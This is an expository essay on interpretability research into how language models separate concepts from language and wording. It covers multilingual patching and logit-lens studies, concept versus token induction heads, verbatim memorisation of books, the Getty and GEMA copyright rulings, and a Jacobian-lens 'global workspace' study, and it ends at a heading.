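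One weakness of this test is that Chinese was among the five input languages, so one of the averaged activations came from the word the model had to produce. A second experiment mostly avoids this problem. The researchers patched averaged activations into a prompt that asked for a dictionary-style definition, and for definitions in French they used source prompts that contained no French. The resulting definitions matched the meaning of reference definitions about as well as, or better than, those the model wrote when asked directly. This also makes it harder to describe the averaged activation as a tendency to say the word for "book" in whatever language fits, because a definition of a book needn't contain that word.

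The averaging result doesn't rule out all entanglement. If each language shifted the concept a little, the average could still be close enough to the original to work. The words were also easy ones, from a list of 200 things that people can draw. Dumas and colleagues didn't test concepts that belong to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

The gain from averaging appeared in all the other models the researchers tried it on: Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, which was trained specifically to be multilingual. They also ran the definition test on Gemma 2 2B, with similar results. In Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, the range of layers in which a patch changed only the language was less distinct, which suggests that these models compute the language and the concept more nearly at the same time.

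### The order changes with the task

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues used similar patches on factual prompts in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024). A prompt such as "France's capital is" contains a subject (France) and a relation (capital of), and the model has to supply the object (Paris). They copied the activation at the last token of an English prompt into a second prompt, which was in another language in two of their three setups.

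Suppose the other prompt is "El idioma oficial de Francia es" ("The official language of France is"). In two of the models tested, XGLM and EuroLLM, a patch in the middle layers often made the model name the capital, in Spanish, instead of the official language. So the activation already carried the relation but not yet the output language. Patches at slightly later layers carried both. When the other prompt was "La capital de Alemania es" ("The capital of Germany is"), these later patches often made the model answer "Berlin", with the English spelling, so it still took the subject from the Spanish prompt.

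Dumas and colleagues describe this as the opposite of the order they found in translation, where the language came first. The two results conflict less than that suggests, because a relation such as "capital of" tells the model what to look up, and the answer still comes after the language, as LEMON did in translation. In both tasks, the model seems able to combine a part found in one language with a part found in another.

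This didn't work for the third model, mT5, which has one network to read the input and another to write the output. The relation and the language reached the last token at about the same time, and patches rarely produced an answer with only one of them changed. Fierro and colleagues couldn't tell whether mT5 entangles the two or just collects them together. Independent control may therefore depend on the architecture, or at least be harder to demonstrate in some architectures.

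### Antonyms in English, French and Chinese

Patching whole activations shows that language and concept can be separated, but not which parts of the network are responsible. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced those parts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and learns to imitate the small networks inside each layer using features that people can interpret more easily. They then drew a graph of which features influenced which others as the model produced an answer.

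The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, features for smallness and for antonyms together activated features for largeness. Other features tracked the prompt's language, for example by responding to an opening quotation mark in French, and led to the word for "large" in that language. Of the 27 features in the parts of the graph labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. But only 10 of the 27 had enough influence to remain in the simplified graph for every prompt, so some features mattered more on some prompts than on others.

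Lindsey and colleagues then changed each ingredient separately in the real model:

- Replacing the antonym features with synonym features, taken from an English prompt, made the model give a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- Replacing the smallness features with features for heat, again from English, made it give an antonym of "hot" in the right language.
- Replacing the early features that track the language changed the language of the answer and kept its meaning.

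These edits support both halves of independent control, using a method quite different from patching. However, the synonym edit only worked with features at about four times their normal strength, which put the model well outside its ordinary range of activity. The step from "small" to "large" also seems to run through attention, which the method can't trace. The researchers say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from those successes.

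To see how common shared features were beyond these prompts, they collected paragraphs on many topics along with translations, and recorded which features became active anywhere in each version. If $A$ is the set of features active on an English paragraph and $B$ the set active on its translation, the overlap is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

They compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Features near the beginning and end of the model were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle were shared much more often. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports a similar pattern of shared representations inside the model and language-specific decoding in later layers. The researchers could change the output language by intervening on a few language features in the final layers.

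Sharing also increased with model size. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model. The increase was largest between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese, where the different scripts leave a model fewer similar spellings to rely on. If the trend continues, today's much larger models should share even more, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence of a trend.

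### Neutral or English?

A shared representation could belong to no particular language, or it could be an English one that the model uses for every language. Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested this in Llama 2 with the logit lens. For example, they prompted the model to translate French "fleur" into Chinese "花". The lens showed nothing relevant in the first half of the layers, then "flower", and only near the end "花", even though the task didn't involve English. They concluded that the model works in a concept space that isn't tied to any language but lies closer to English words than to those of other languages.

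Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, proposed that models represent inputs with similar meanings close together, whatever form they come in, and that the words of the model's main training language make this shared space partly readable. The name comes from a theory that one region of the human brain combines information from the different senses. If $M(x)$ is the model's representation of a text $x$, the hypothesis predicts

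$$\mathrm{sim}\big(M(x_{\text{en}}), M(x_{\text{zh}})\big) > \mathrm{sim}\big(M(x_{\text{en}}), M(u_{\text{zh}})\big),$$

where $x_{\text{zh}}$ is the Chinese translation of $x_{\text{en}}$, and $u_{\text{zh}}$ is an unrelated Chinese text. On 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, translations were more similar than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. The pattern extended beyond languages. The representation of "5+3" was closer to that of "two plus six" than to those of sums with a different value, and Wu and colleagues report similar effects for computer code, images and sound.

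They also gave Llama 3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese passages from Wikipedia. Between roughly layers 17 and 31, the logit lens gave the English translation of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese word. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, the pattern reversed, and the lens favoured Chinese in some layers when the text was English. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) applied the same lens to models with different main languages, and Schut, Gal and Farquhar report that two models trained heavily on Japanese were centred on Japanese. So English has no special status apart from its share of the training data.

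In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) defend the stronger view that models make decisions about meaning in English. They had four models write freely instead of translating single words. As Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the logit lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but grammatical words such as "du" and "le" did not appear in English first. When the models wrote in Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared in the layers for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, which was trained mainly on English, and for 41% in Aya 23 35B, which covers 23 languages.

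Most of this evidence depends on the logit lens, which can make a neutral activation look English. The lens scores each token by taking the dot product of the activation and that token's row of the unembedding matrix. In a made-up case with two dimensions, the first represents the concept FLOWER and the second represents language, with English positive and Chinese negative. If the row for "flower" is $(3, 1)$ and the row for "花" is $(2, -1)$, then an activation of $(2, 0)$, which contains the concept but no language, gives them scores of 6 and 4. The lens therefore makes "flower" $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as "花", only because the English row extends further along the concept direction. English rows might well be longer in real models, since English words are so frequent in training.

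The reversal in Baichuan-2 doesn't answer this objection, because the Chinese rows might be longer in a mostly Chinese model. The results for BLOOM, whose training data are more balanced, are more helpful. No language dominated its middle layers, and the closest tokens there were mostly symbols with no clear meaning, but translations still had more similar representations than unrelated sentences did. A model can evidently have a shared representation that doesn't look like English or any other language through the lens.

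The steering experiments of Schut and colleagues don't rely on the lens. They computed directions for 72 target words from sentences in each of five languages, then tried to steer the models into using those words. Directions computed from English generally worked best, even when the output was in another language. They argue that if the space were neutral, directions from every language should work equally well. That follows only if the models represent sentences equally well in every language. A model trained on far more English may form less noisy representations of English sentences, which would give better directions even in a neutral space. Averaging over languages helps, which also suggests that representations from a single language contain some noise.

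Schut and colleagues found evidence of sharing as well. They mixed the activations for "the capital of Canada" in English and Dutch in different proportions,

$$h = \alpha\, h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1 - \alpha)\, h_{\text{English}},$$

and the model's accuracy generally stayed between its accuracies in the two languages. That is what one would expect if both activations contain the same OTTAWA part plus a different language part. The models did tend to answer mixtures in English.

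Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's shared features for largeness often had stronger direct connections to "large" and "big" than to their French or Chinese equivalents, which relied more on separate language features. They describe this as a multilingual representation with English as the default output. That seems the best reading of the evidence as a whole. It explains why English appears in lens readouts, including the Jacobian-lens readout of Claude's answer to a Chinese prompt, without assuming that the model first chooses an English word and then translates it.

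Schut and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may come partly from the tasks, since choosing one correct word is different from writing an open-ended sentence. They also raise the possibility that a model encodes a concept in several ways and uses only some of them when it writes. In that case, one experiment could correctly find a language-neutral representation and another an English one in the same model.

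### When knowledge doesn't carry over

Models often don't know the same facts in every language they can read and write, which suggests that not all of their knowledge is attached to shared concepts. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues start from the observation that models can answer a question in English that requires several facts, but fail on the same question in another language. They ask whether the model lacks the facts or can't retrieve them.

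Fierro and colleagues also found large gaps between languages. EuroLLM correctly completed 2,332 facts in English, 1,913 in Spanish and 799 in Turkish. These numbers exaggerate the difference in knowledge, because the test for this model used only sentences that end with the answer, and Turkish normally puts the verb last. But the patching results suggest how a model could know a fact and still fail to state it. The subject and the relation transferred between languages, while the step that retrieves the answer already depended on the output language, so a failure at that step would not affect the shared part. The study doesn't show how many failures happen this way, because it analysed only questions that the models got right.

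There is good evidence that models use the same internal concepts across languages for common words and simple facts in the middle layers, but much less evidence that this holds for knowledge in general. A model with a shared concept of France may still be unable to recall in Turkish some of what it learned about France in English. A good test would be to take a question that the model answers only in English, patch the subject's activation from the English prompt into the Turkish one, and see whether the Turkish answer improves. An improvement would mean that the Turkish prompt had failed to activate the shared concept properly. Otherwise, the problem would more likely be in retrieving the answer or putting it into Turkish.

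The evidence that meaning and language can be controlled independently is stronger, because experimenters have changed each while keeping the other fixed, in several models and with two methods. But language is an unusually easy aspect of expression to separate from meaning. It usually stays the same for a whole passage and is obvious from the prompt, so a model can determine it once and apply it to every word. The choice between "big" and "large", or between a blunt sentence and a polite one, is much more closely tied to what the sentence means.

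## Does a model store wording as well as meaning?

Language models can quote a sentence exactly, so they must keep its words, at least for a while. If a model kept only the concept LARGE, it couldn't tell whether the sentence used "big" or "large". If wording and meaning depend on different parts of the network, damaging the part for wording should make the model paraphrase when asked to copy, and damaging the part for meaning should leave it able to copy but not translate.

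### Two ways of copying

Attention works through many small units called heads. Researchers already knew about *induction heads*, which copy one token at a time. Suppose a text contains "waxwing", split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". When "w" appears again later, an induction head finds the token that followed the first "w" and makes "ax" more likely. This works for any string, including nonsense, but it doesn't explain how a model translates "pommes de terre" as "potatoes", since their tokens don't correspond.

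Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, argue that models also have concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. The idea comes from the psychology of reading, which suggests that people can either sound out a word's letters or recognise the word as a unit. In 1966 two psychologists described a man who, after a brain injury, read CANARY as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school". He could still understand the meanings of words even though he could no longer read their letters.

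To find the two kinds of head, the researchers wrote prompts containing a string of random tokens followed by a name or phrase of several tokens, such as "waxwing". The random string then appeared again, followed by the first token, "w". In a corrupted version of the prompt, they replaced the first half with other random tokens, so there was nothing to copy. They then patched the output of one head at a time from the intact prompt into the corrupted one, at the position just before the second "w". If $c_2$ is the second token of the phrase ("ax"), the head's concept copying score is the average over 1,024 phrases of

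$$P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted prompt, head patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted prompt}).$$

The next token after the patched position is "w", so a head that makes "ax" more likely one step later must have carried information about more than the next token. The token copying score is computed the same way, but with random tokens in place of the phrase, and it measures the probability of the next token.

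Few heads scored highly on both measures. Token heads mostly attended to the next token to copy, while concept heads mostly attended to the last token of the next word, where models tend to gather information about the whole word. But the effects of single heads were tiny. In Llama-2-7b, the best concept head raised the probability of the right token by about 0.1 percentage points, and the next best raised it by about 0.01.

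A high concept copying score also doesn't prove that a head carries meaning, because a head that carried the spelling of "waxwing" as one chunk would pass the same test. The better evidence comes from ablation, in which Feucht and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top-scoring heads with their average values on unrelated text. They then gave the model a list of ten words and had it write a matching list of translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. In Llama-2-7b the results were:

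| Task | Concept heads ablated | Token heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | little change | fails |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | accuracy drops | little change |
| Copying English words | little change | little change |

This is the double dissociation that neuroscientists look for in patients. The researchers chose the token heads for their effect on random tokens, so removing those heads was almost certain to impair the copying of random tokens. The more informative findings are that the model could still translate without them, and that it translated worse without heads chosen only for copying names and phrases. It could still copy English words after either ablation, presumably because either route can copy them. The pattern was similar in Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b but less clear in Pythia-6.9b, and the separation was weaker for words that are a single token.

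The researchers also asked the damaged models to copy whole sentences. With 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7b turned "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" into "I have reread my comments on his lines". When asked to copy a short piece of Python code, Llama-3-8b rewrote a loop in an equivalent but more compact form.

These examples go beyond the translation experiments because the wording changed within a single language. They are still weak evidence for independent control. The first paraphrase lost "not without pleasure", which is part of the meaning, and the researchers chose 32 heads because that number produced paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether. Ablation also gives researchers no way to choose the new wording, since it only stops the model from keeping the old one.

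Patching gave more control, at least over language. When the researchers copied the outputs of 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt about "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt, Llama-2-7b tended to write the Chinese word for "child". Copying the outputs of a different set, *function vector heads*, which help carry the task, changed the language of the answer but kept the concept the same. So the separation other researchers found between layers also appears between heads.

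### Arithmetic with meanings and spellings

If some heads copy meanings and others copy tokens, their weights should show which parts of an activation hold which kind of information. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used this idea to revisit the famous claim that the word vectors for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" give roughly the vector for "queen".

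Each head has a matrix $V$ that reads from the residual stream and a matrix $O$ that writes the result back. Their product determines what the head would pass on from any given activation. Adding these products over the 80 best concept heads gives a *concept lens*,

$$L = \sum_{\text{heads}} O V,$$

and the 80 best token heads give a *token lens* in the same way. To test an analogy, the researchers put each word after a fixed phrase such as "She travelled to" and recorded its activation in Llama-2-7b. They then checked whether, among all the words in the task, the one closest to

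$$L\,h_{\text{Athens}} - L\,h_{\text{Greece}} + L\,h_{\text{China}}$$

was "Beijing". With the concept lens, accuracy on such analogies reached 80%, compared with 47% for the raw activations.

A simple model explains why the raw activations do worse. Suppose each activation is the sum of a meaning part $m$ and a spelling part $s$. The arithmetic then gives

$$(m_{\text{Athens}} - m_{\text{Greece}} + m_{\text{China}}) + (s_{\text{Athens}} - s_{\text{Greece}} + s_{\text{China}}).$$

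The first bracket should be close to the meaning of "Beijing", but the second won't necessarily resemble its spelling. A lens that shrinks the spelling part removes most of the noise this adds.

The token lens did better on changes in word form, such as "coding" minus "code" plus "dance", which gives "dancing". Plural nouns worked with either lens, while plural verbs worked only with the token lens. That makes sense, because "cows" means something different from "cow", but the choice between "search" and "searches" depends mostly on the subject of the sentence.

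The word "subspaces" in the title could mislead, because each full lens can pass on information from all 4,096 dimensions of the activation. Keeping only the strongest 256 dimensions of each lens didn't hurt accuracy, so each seems to rely on a much smaller space. But these two smaller spaces could overlap, and the plural nouns suggest that the information in them does.

### Books in the weights

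In all these experiments, the text to copy was in the prompt. A model can also reproduce text that appeared only in its training data, so the wording must somehow be in its weights.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights are public, in more than 3,000 experiments. Extraction means starting a model with a piece of a book and seeing whether it continues in the author's words. The amount of memorised text varied by book and model. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some completely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given only the book's first few words, and with no randomness in the procedure, the model reproduced the whole book almost verbatim.

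Good guessing can't explain a result like this. The probability that a model produces a particular passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token:

$$P(\text{passage}) = \prod_{i} P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens}).$$

A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, which would be remarkably good for ordinary prose, will reproduce a 100-token passage about once in 38,000 attempts. At 0.99 per token, it will succeed more than a third of the time. Knowing a novel's plot perfectly isn't enough to predict each next word with 99% confidence, so a model that recites the novel must have stored its wording as well as whatever it represents about the story.

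Extraction doesn't show where the network stores that wording, or whether the token heads help to recite it. Ablating those heads while Llama 3.1 70B recites the novel would test whether they help. If the model began to paraphrase, reciting from memory would rely on the same heads as copying from the prompt. If it still recited the novel word for word, it would be using some other mechanism.

### Two court rulings

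In November 2025 two courts had to decide what a trained model contains, and they reached what look like opposite answers.

The first case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the company Stability AI. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court in London rejected the claim that the model was an "infringing copy" of photographs used to train it. Getty Images, a photo agency, had dropped its broader claims during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and Stability had blocked the prompts behind the outputs Getty complained about. That left a claim about bringing the model into the country. Getty accepted that the model didn't store the photographs, but argued that it was still an infringing copy because making it had involved copying them.

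The judge agreed with Getty that an infringing copy could be intangible, like a downloadable file. But she held that something is an infringing copy only if it has contained a copy at some point, and that the weights never had. According to the expert evidence, one set of training images took up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of an early version of the model took up 3.44 gigabytes, roughly 64,000 times less.

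That rules out storing every image, but not storing a few of them. Experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical copies of training images, most likely when an image appears many times in the data. There was no evidence that it had copied any of Getty's photographs this way. It had, in a sense, copied Getty's watermarks, which appeared on some generated images, and the judge partly upheld a separate trade mark claim on that basis. The model had learned a specific visual form that recurred across its training images, much as a language model learns a stock phrase.

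She later gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" (Tobitt, 2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, in the same week that the law firm Pinsent Masons published *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA, which manages the rights of songwriters and composers, sued two OpenAI companies because ChatGPT would reproduce large parts of these lyrics verbatim in reply to simple requests. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. Klos (2025) reported in *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* that the decisive question was whether this training had led the models to memorise and reproduce them. According to Chambers' *The historic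 ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*, OpenAI argued that its models reflect statistical patterns and don't store specific texts.

The court largely sided with GEMA. It found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o "reproducibly contained" the lyrics, in the words of the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. It also held that memorising the lyrics was itself a reproduction under copyright law, so both the storage in the weights and the output infringed. German law has an exception for automated analysis of text and data, but the court held that it doesn't cover permanent memorisation, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* explains. The court dismissed a claim that OpenAI had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. The ruling isn't final, and the case is now before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

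The two rulings differ in large part because the facts differed. In London, Getty conceded that the model didn't contain its photographs, while in Munich the model produced the lyrics when someone asked for them. Under the London judge's reasoning, a model that did store a copy could presumably be infringing.

A statistical pattern precise enough to regenerate a lyric stores it, just as a compressed file stores a text without containing readable words. So the contrast OpenAI's defence draws between statistical patterns and stored text doesn't really hold. The Munich court inferred storage from the output, which is reasonable for long verbatim passages, but an interpretability researcher would still want to know which part of the network holds them.

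### Ideas and expression in copyright law

Copyright law generally protects an author's expression and leaves the underlying ideas free for anyone to use. This boundary differs from the one between concept and output, although the two sound similar.

In copyright law, expression covers much of a work's meaning as well as its particular words or image. A French translation of *Harry Potter* shares almost no words with the original, yet a publisher needs permission to sell it. Even a retelling in new English wording can infringe if it follows the characters and scenes closely enough. The idea that anyone may use is much more general, such as an orphan who goes to a school for wizards. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* reports that the Munich ruling depended on whether the original elements of the lyrics remained recognisable in the output. That is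 a looser standard than requiring every token to match.

A lot of exact wording, however, has no copyright protection. A model that recites "To be or not to be" has stored expression in the researchers' sense, but the line is not under copyright. The same is true of a bare statement of fact such as "Paris is the capital of France".

Finding a concept layer wouldn't settle a copyright case. Suppose a model stored a recent novel only as concepts not tied to any language. If those concepts were detailed enough to regenerate the book scene by scene, the model might still contain what the law calls the author's expression, even without her words.

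## Are there intermediate concepts that are neither input nor output?

In the translation and copying experiments, the model usually went on to write a word for the concept it held. For example, a model that holds BOOK while translating soon writes "libro", so a sceptic can argue that the concept is an early stage of producing the word. This is harder to argue for the spider sentence, because the model has to infer SPIDER from the prompt and then answers "8", which names a different concept.

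Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic collected many such cases in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the July 2026 study that the spider example comes from. They worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key experiments on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains comments that Anthropic invited from two neuroscientists, four researchers who study possible consciousness in AI, and Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and repeated some of the experiments on an open model.

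### How the Jacobian lens works

Suppose a researcher adds a tiny vector $\delta$ to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and moves the final vector at some position $t'$, which can be the same position or a later one. If $\delta$ is small enough, the movement is approximately

$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta.$$

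The matrix on the right is a Jacobian. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final vector changes as one number in the middle vector changes. Multiplying the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives the change in each token's score.

A Jacobian from a single text mixes two things. In the spider sentence, strengthening SPIDER may raise the score for "8", but only because the sentence asks about legs. In a ghost story it might raise the score for "web" instead. The researchers wanted the effect that carries over from text to text, so they averaged over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

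$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that strengthening SPIDER raises the score for "spider" by 0.2 in every text, and the score for "8" by 0.9 in only one text in a thousand. Averaged over all the texts, the effect on "spider" is still 0.2, but the effect on "8" is 0.0009.

The readout applies this average to an activation and then scores the tokens as usual:

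$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,N(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the *J-lens vector* for one token. Apart from the rescaling step $N$, an activation's score for "spider" is the dot product of the activation and the J-lens vector for "spider".

The researchers change a concept by swapping two of these vectors. They put the vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s \; v_t]$ and work out how much of each the activation contains, $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. Then they exchange the two amounts:

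$$h \leftarrow h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big),$$

where $\sigma$ reverses the order of the entries of $c$.

In two dimensions, let the "spider" vector be $(5,0)$, the "ant" vector $(3,4)$ and the activation $(23,4)$, which is four times the "spider" vector plus one times the "ant" vector. Swapping these amounts gives one times "spider" plus four times "ant", which is $(17,16)$. The swap lowers the score for "spider" from 115 to 85 and raises the score for "ant" from 85 to 115. The method exchanges amounts rather than scores because the scores include the overlap between the vectors, which accounted for 60 of the original 85 for "ant". In a real model, the swap doesn't change anything in the activation at right angles to both vectors.

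There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so sums of them can generally reach any activation. The researchers therefore allow only a few vectors at a time, usually no more than 25, and only in positive amounts. The *J-space* is the set of activations that these sums can produce. The size of the limit matters. With the three directions 120 degrees apart in the superposition example, a limit of one direction gives three rays from the origin, while a limit of two gives the whole plane.

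Most of what the model computes lies outside the J-space. The J-space part of an activation never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random vectors could.

### Changing the middle step

The spider prompt is a *two-hop* question, because the model needs one fact to reach another. Gurnee and colleagues wrote 50 such prompts and swapped each unspoken middle concept for a random one of the same kind. The answer that fitted the new concept became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

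Swapping the middle concepts, such as "spider" and "ant", took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers themselves. If the middle-concept swaps changed the answer directly, because the "spider" vector contains a little of "8" and the "ant" vector a little of "6", both kinds of swap should have worked at the same depth.

Nanda considered a subtler alternative in his review. A model that completes "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" may have no separate step for France. It could combine a general Frenchness with the request for a capital and get "Paris" in one step, and the "France" vector would work because it also carries Frenchness. Nanda thinks the difference in depth makes this unlikely, because if it were true, "France" and "Paris" should be about equally effective at the same layers. But in his replication on Qwen 3.6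 27B, they were about equally effective on some of the prompts he looked at.

A successful swap doesn't show that the J-space is the part of the activation that matters. To test this, the researchers also located each middle concept without the lens. For CHINA, they averaged activations over prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split the resulting vector into its J-space part and the remainder, and tried swapping each on 90 prompts:

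| What the researchers swapped | Answer followed the swap |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged vector | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

The J-space part typically made up only 10–15% of the vector's variance but produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that the remainder works mainly by making later layers write the new concept into the J-space. However, the researchers held the J-space values at their levels from the normal run, which used the original concept. This blocks the new concept but also keeps supplying the old one, so 6% may understate what the remainder can do alone.

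In longer calculations, the intermediate results appear in order. As Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21 first, then 42 a little deeper in the network, and 49 only near the end. In activation patching experiments, the steps took effect at the same depths. Sonnet 4.5 could also calculate while writing something unrelated. When it was told to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", it copied the sentence, and in the middle of "crookedly" the lens showed "nine" and then "seven".

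The intermediate concept can also be a decision. In one test, researchers gave the model a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked for a single letter. The lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one, and swapping them reversed the model's choice in both versions. Nanda found this experiment particularly compelling because he could see no good reason for the model to represent "switch" at the end of the question unless it used that decision to choose the letter.

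### One concept, several uses

The France-to-China experiment tested whether different parts of the network can use the same vector. It covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each, such as a country's capital or an animal's features. The researchers tried 12 swaps on each question, for a total of 192. Of these, 76 worked, and 101 worked when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps.

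Country swaps worked best, number swaps worked poorly, and most failures occurred where the lens had shown the original concept only weakly. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the vectors for number tokens may not match the way it represents numbers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The network's weights also seem particularly suited to carrying J-lens vectors. In the middle layers, the small networks that process each position amplify these vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and some attention heads specialise in copying them to later positions. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space works like a global workspace, which in one theory of the brain is a shared store that makes information available to many specialised systems.

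Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who contributed to the collection by Dehaene and colleagues, accept that the models have a privileged set of representations available for report and reasoning, but they aren't sure that these representations form a single system. The lens selects vectors by their effect on later output, so it should tend to find influential ones even if each affects output through a separate mechanism.

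Some uses of a concept don't involve the J-space. In the experiment on Spanish passages, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed which famous author the model named, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer that depended on naming or reasoning about the language. For one passage, the model's answer about the country's old currency changed from the peseta to the franc. The model could still detect a French sentence planted among the Spanish ones. The lens showed "Spanish" at similar rates in all these tasks, so its appearance in the readout didn't show whether the model was using it.

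The contrast was sharper for line length. To continue a text with fixed-width lines, a model has to track the number of characters. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the forties for the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked the model about the count, as in the first-letter test, numbers appeared and the same swap changed the answer. So the model can use information that the lens doesn't show, and bring it into the J-space when a question requires it.

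### Removing the J-space

The researchers also tried removing most of the J-space's contents. At each token, over a range of layers, they removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors, except any that named one of the model's ten most likely next tokens. Without this exception, they might have removed the answer itself. Most predictions on ordinary text changed little, but accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero at the strongest setting.

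Across fourteen tasks, the damaged Sonnet 4.5 kept nearly all its ability to answer multiple-choice questions, classify sentiment, judge whether sentences were grammatical, find the odd one out and extract answers from a passage. It did much worse at translation, summaries, analogies, trivia, simple ciphers, sonnets and two-hop questions, scoring well below an undamaged Haiku 4.5. Its maths performance fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because it could then read intermediate results instead of holding them internally.

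*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the first group of tasks as automatic and the second as requiring flexible reasoning. The tasks fit this division only loosely. Trivia questions and many multiple-choice questions both ask for facts, yet the two fell into different groups. Most tasks in the first group let the model choose from given options or copy from the prompt, while those in the second made it produce its own answer. The J-space might therefore matter partly for producing answers and not only for reasoning. The researchers suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, but then the claim that automatic tasks don't need it would be true by definition.

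The J-space seems to hold intermediate concepts only in the middle of the network. Readouts are mostly noise in about the first 38% of the network's depth. From there to about 92%, they show abstract content that often persists across neighbouring tokens. In the last few layers, they show the next token instead, such as "edly" partway through "crookedly".

Most evidence for these boundaries comes from the lens itself, so the early layers could contain concepts that it can't detect. In one experiment that avoids this problem, researchers blended the input vectors of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and measured how closely later activations resembled each country. In the early layers, the activations changed roughly in proportion to the blend. From about layer 38, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched between them at a threshold.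 So something changes at that depth, but the earlier layers could still contain concepts that the lens can't detect.

In those middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, but they don't necessarily represent 25 separate concepts. When the model had read only "shark" in a list, the lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the words in a list were unrelated, only about six of those read so far appeared anywhere in the middle layers, and one or two at any single layer. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache suggest treating the contents as a single state of mind or context instead of dozens of separate items. One concept may therefore show up as a cluster of related words, none of which names it exactly.

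### Planning a rhyme

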